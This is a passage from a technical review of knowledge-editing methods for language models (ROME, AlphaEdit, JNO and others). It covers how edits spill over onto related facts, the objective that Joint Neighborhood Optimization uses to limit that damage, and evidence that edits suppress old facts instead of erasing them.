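Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, studied how edits to GPT-J affect related facts. For each edit, they assembled some facts that should change with it and some that should not. On average across five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. AlphaEdit produced more of the wanted changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but also more of the unwanted ones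 (71.2% against 65.9%).

Damage was more common when the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the edited key, and when the preserved facts' keys were close to one another. Gradient similarity again predicted wanted changes better than it predicted damage. Wanted changes were also more common when keys were closer, but only up to a point, because two facts with nearly the same key may need different new answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations.

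Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans the values for the edited fact and its expected consequences together. For each planned fact $i$, with key $k_i$ and value $v_i$, it minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes each value produce its new answer $o_i^*$. The second keeps the value close to the MLP's current output, with a stronger penalty when the key resembles that of a fact to be preserved. The variable $d_i$ measures this resemblance. The third term penalizes giving very different values to facts with similar keys. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, the method can reject the edit.

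In a test of 839 edits about popular subjects, JNO had the highest relation specificity in all three models. In LLaMA3, it scored 72.4%, compared with 36.1% for ROME, 55.7% for AlphaEdit and 58.2% for SUIT. It made the requested change 96.2% of the time, slightly less often than AlphaEdit (99.2%), partly because it refused 3.7% of the requests. Without refusals, its relation specificity was 66.5%, so refusals account for only part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues note that holding out more of the related facts from planning would better test whether the benefits extend to facts the editor has not considered.

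### A shared key or an overpowering value

The shared key explains why an edit reaches other questions about the subject, but not why it overrides their answers. *Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), which shares several authors with RETS, attributes the overriding to the search for the new value. The search accepts any vector that produces the new answer, so it can settle on one that promotes "Britain" so strongly that the question has little effect on the output.

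The study covered 100 edits each in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. Early in the search, the gradients were large at both the last subject token and the last relation token, so the model could have used either position to produce the new answer. After the edit, causal tracing showed a much larger rise in the effect of the MLPs at the subject. Some of that rise is unavoidable when the edit is at the subject, so the tracing alone is weak evidence that the value bypasses the relation.

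The repair they propose first finds a hidden state at the last relation token that leads to the new answer, then searches for a value at the subject that reproduces this state. The edit still uses the subject's key, but they report that it does significantly less damage to the subject's other facts, so the shared key cannot account for all of the damage.

Huang and colleagues' results also support this. When they removed the term that limits how far each value moves, relation specificity in LLaMA3 fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. Park and colleagues found that ordinary edits change much more than they need to. Only 24% of an ordinary edit's squared length lay in SUIT's two directions, but that part alone gave the new answer a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the remaining 76%.

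An overpowering value may also attract too much attention. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that wrong answers became more likely as the final position shifted more attention to the edited subject. A large shift in a single head mattered more than the total shift across all heads.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found signs of a mechanism common to many edits. They trained a single mask that sets selected weights in an edited layer to zero. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, setting 10% of the layer's weights to zero made the original answer more probable than the new one again in 82% of edits not used to train the mask. Across three models and two editors, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. In the two models they analyzed further, they attributed the reversal to a drop in excessive attention in later layers. They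 concluded that edits suppress old facts instead of erasing them. They did not test whether the mask also restores the subject's other facts.

Damage to a subject's other facts is weak evidence for relation-agnostic enrichment, because both accounts can explain it. If the subject's vector holds many attributes, a crude edit can mask them. If the vector only identifies the subject, the same edit can distort that identity and disrupt every later lookup. A more careful edit could also change one fact without damaging the others under either account, by changing one stored attribute or by changing the identifying vector in a way that affects only one lookup.

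The wrong answers may be more informative. When a model gives "Syria" as DiCaprio's language, it may just be repeating the word that the edit promotes. But when it gives "Shanghai Shenhua" as Messi's club after an edit to his native language, it is naming a club that the edit never mentioned. The edit may have added Chinese attributes, including a club, to Messi's vector, or a later component may have looked up a club for a player who now seemed Chinese. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the edited model only Messi's name and checking whether a decoder trained on other players finds the new club in his vector.
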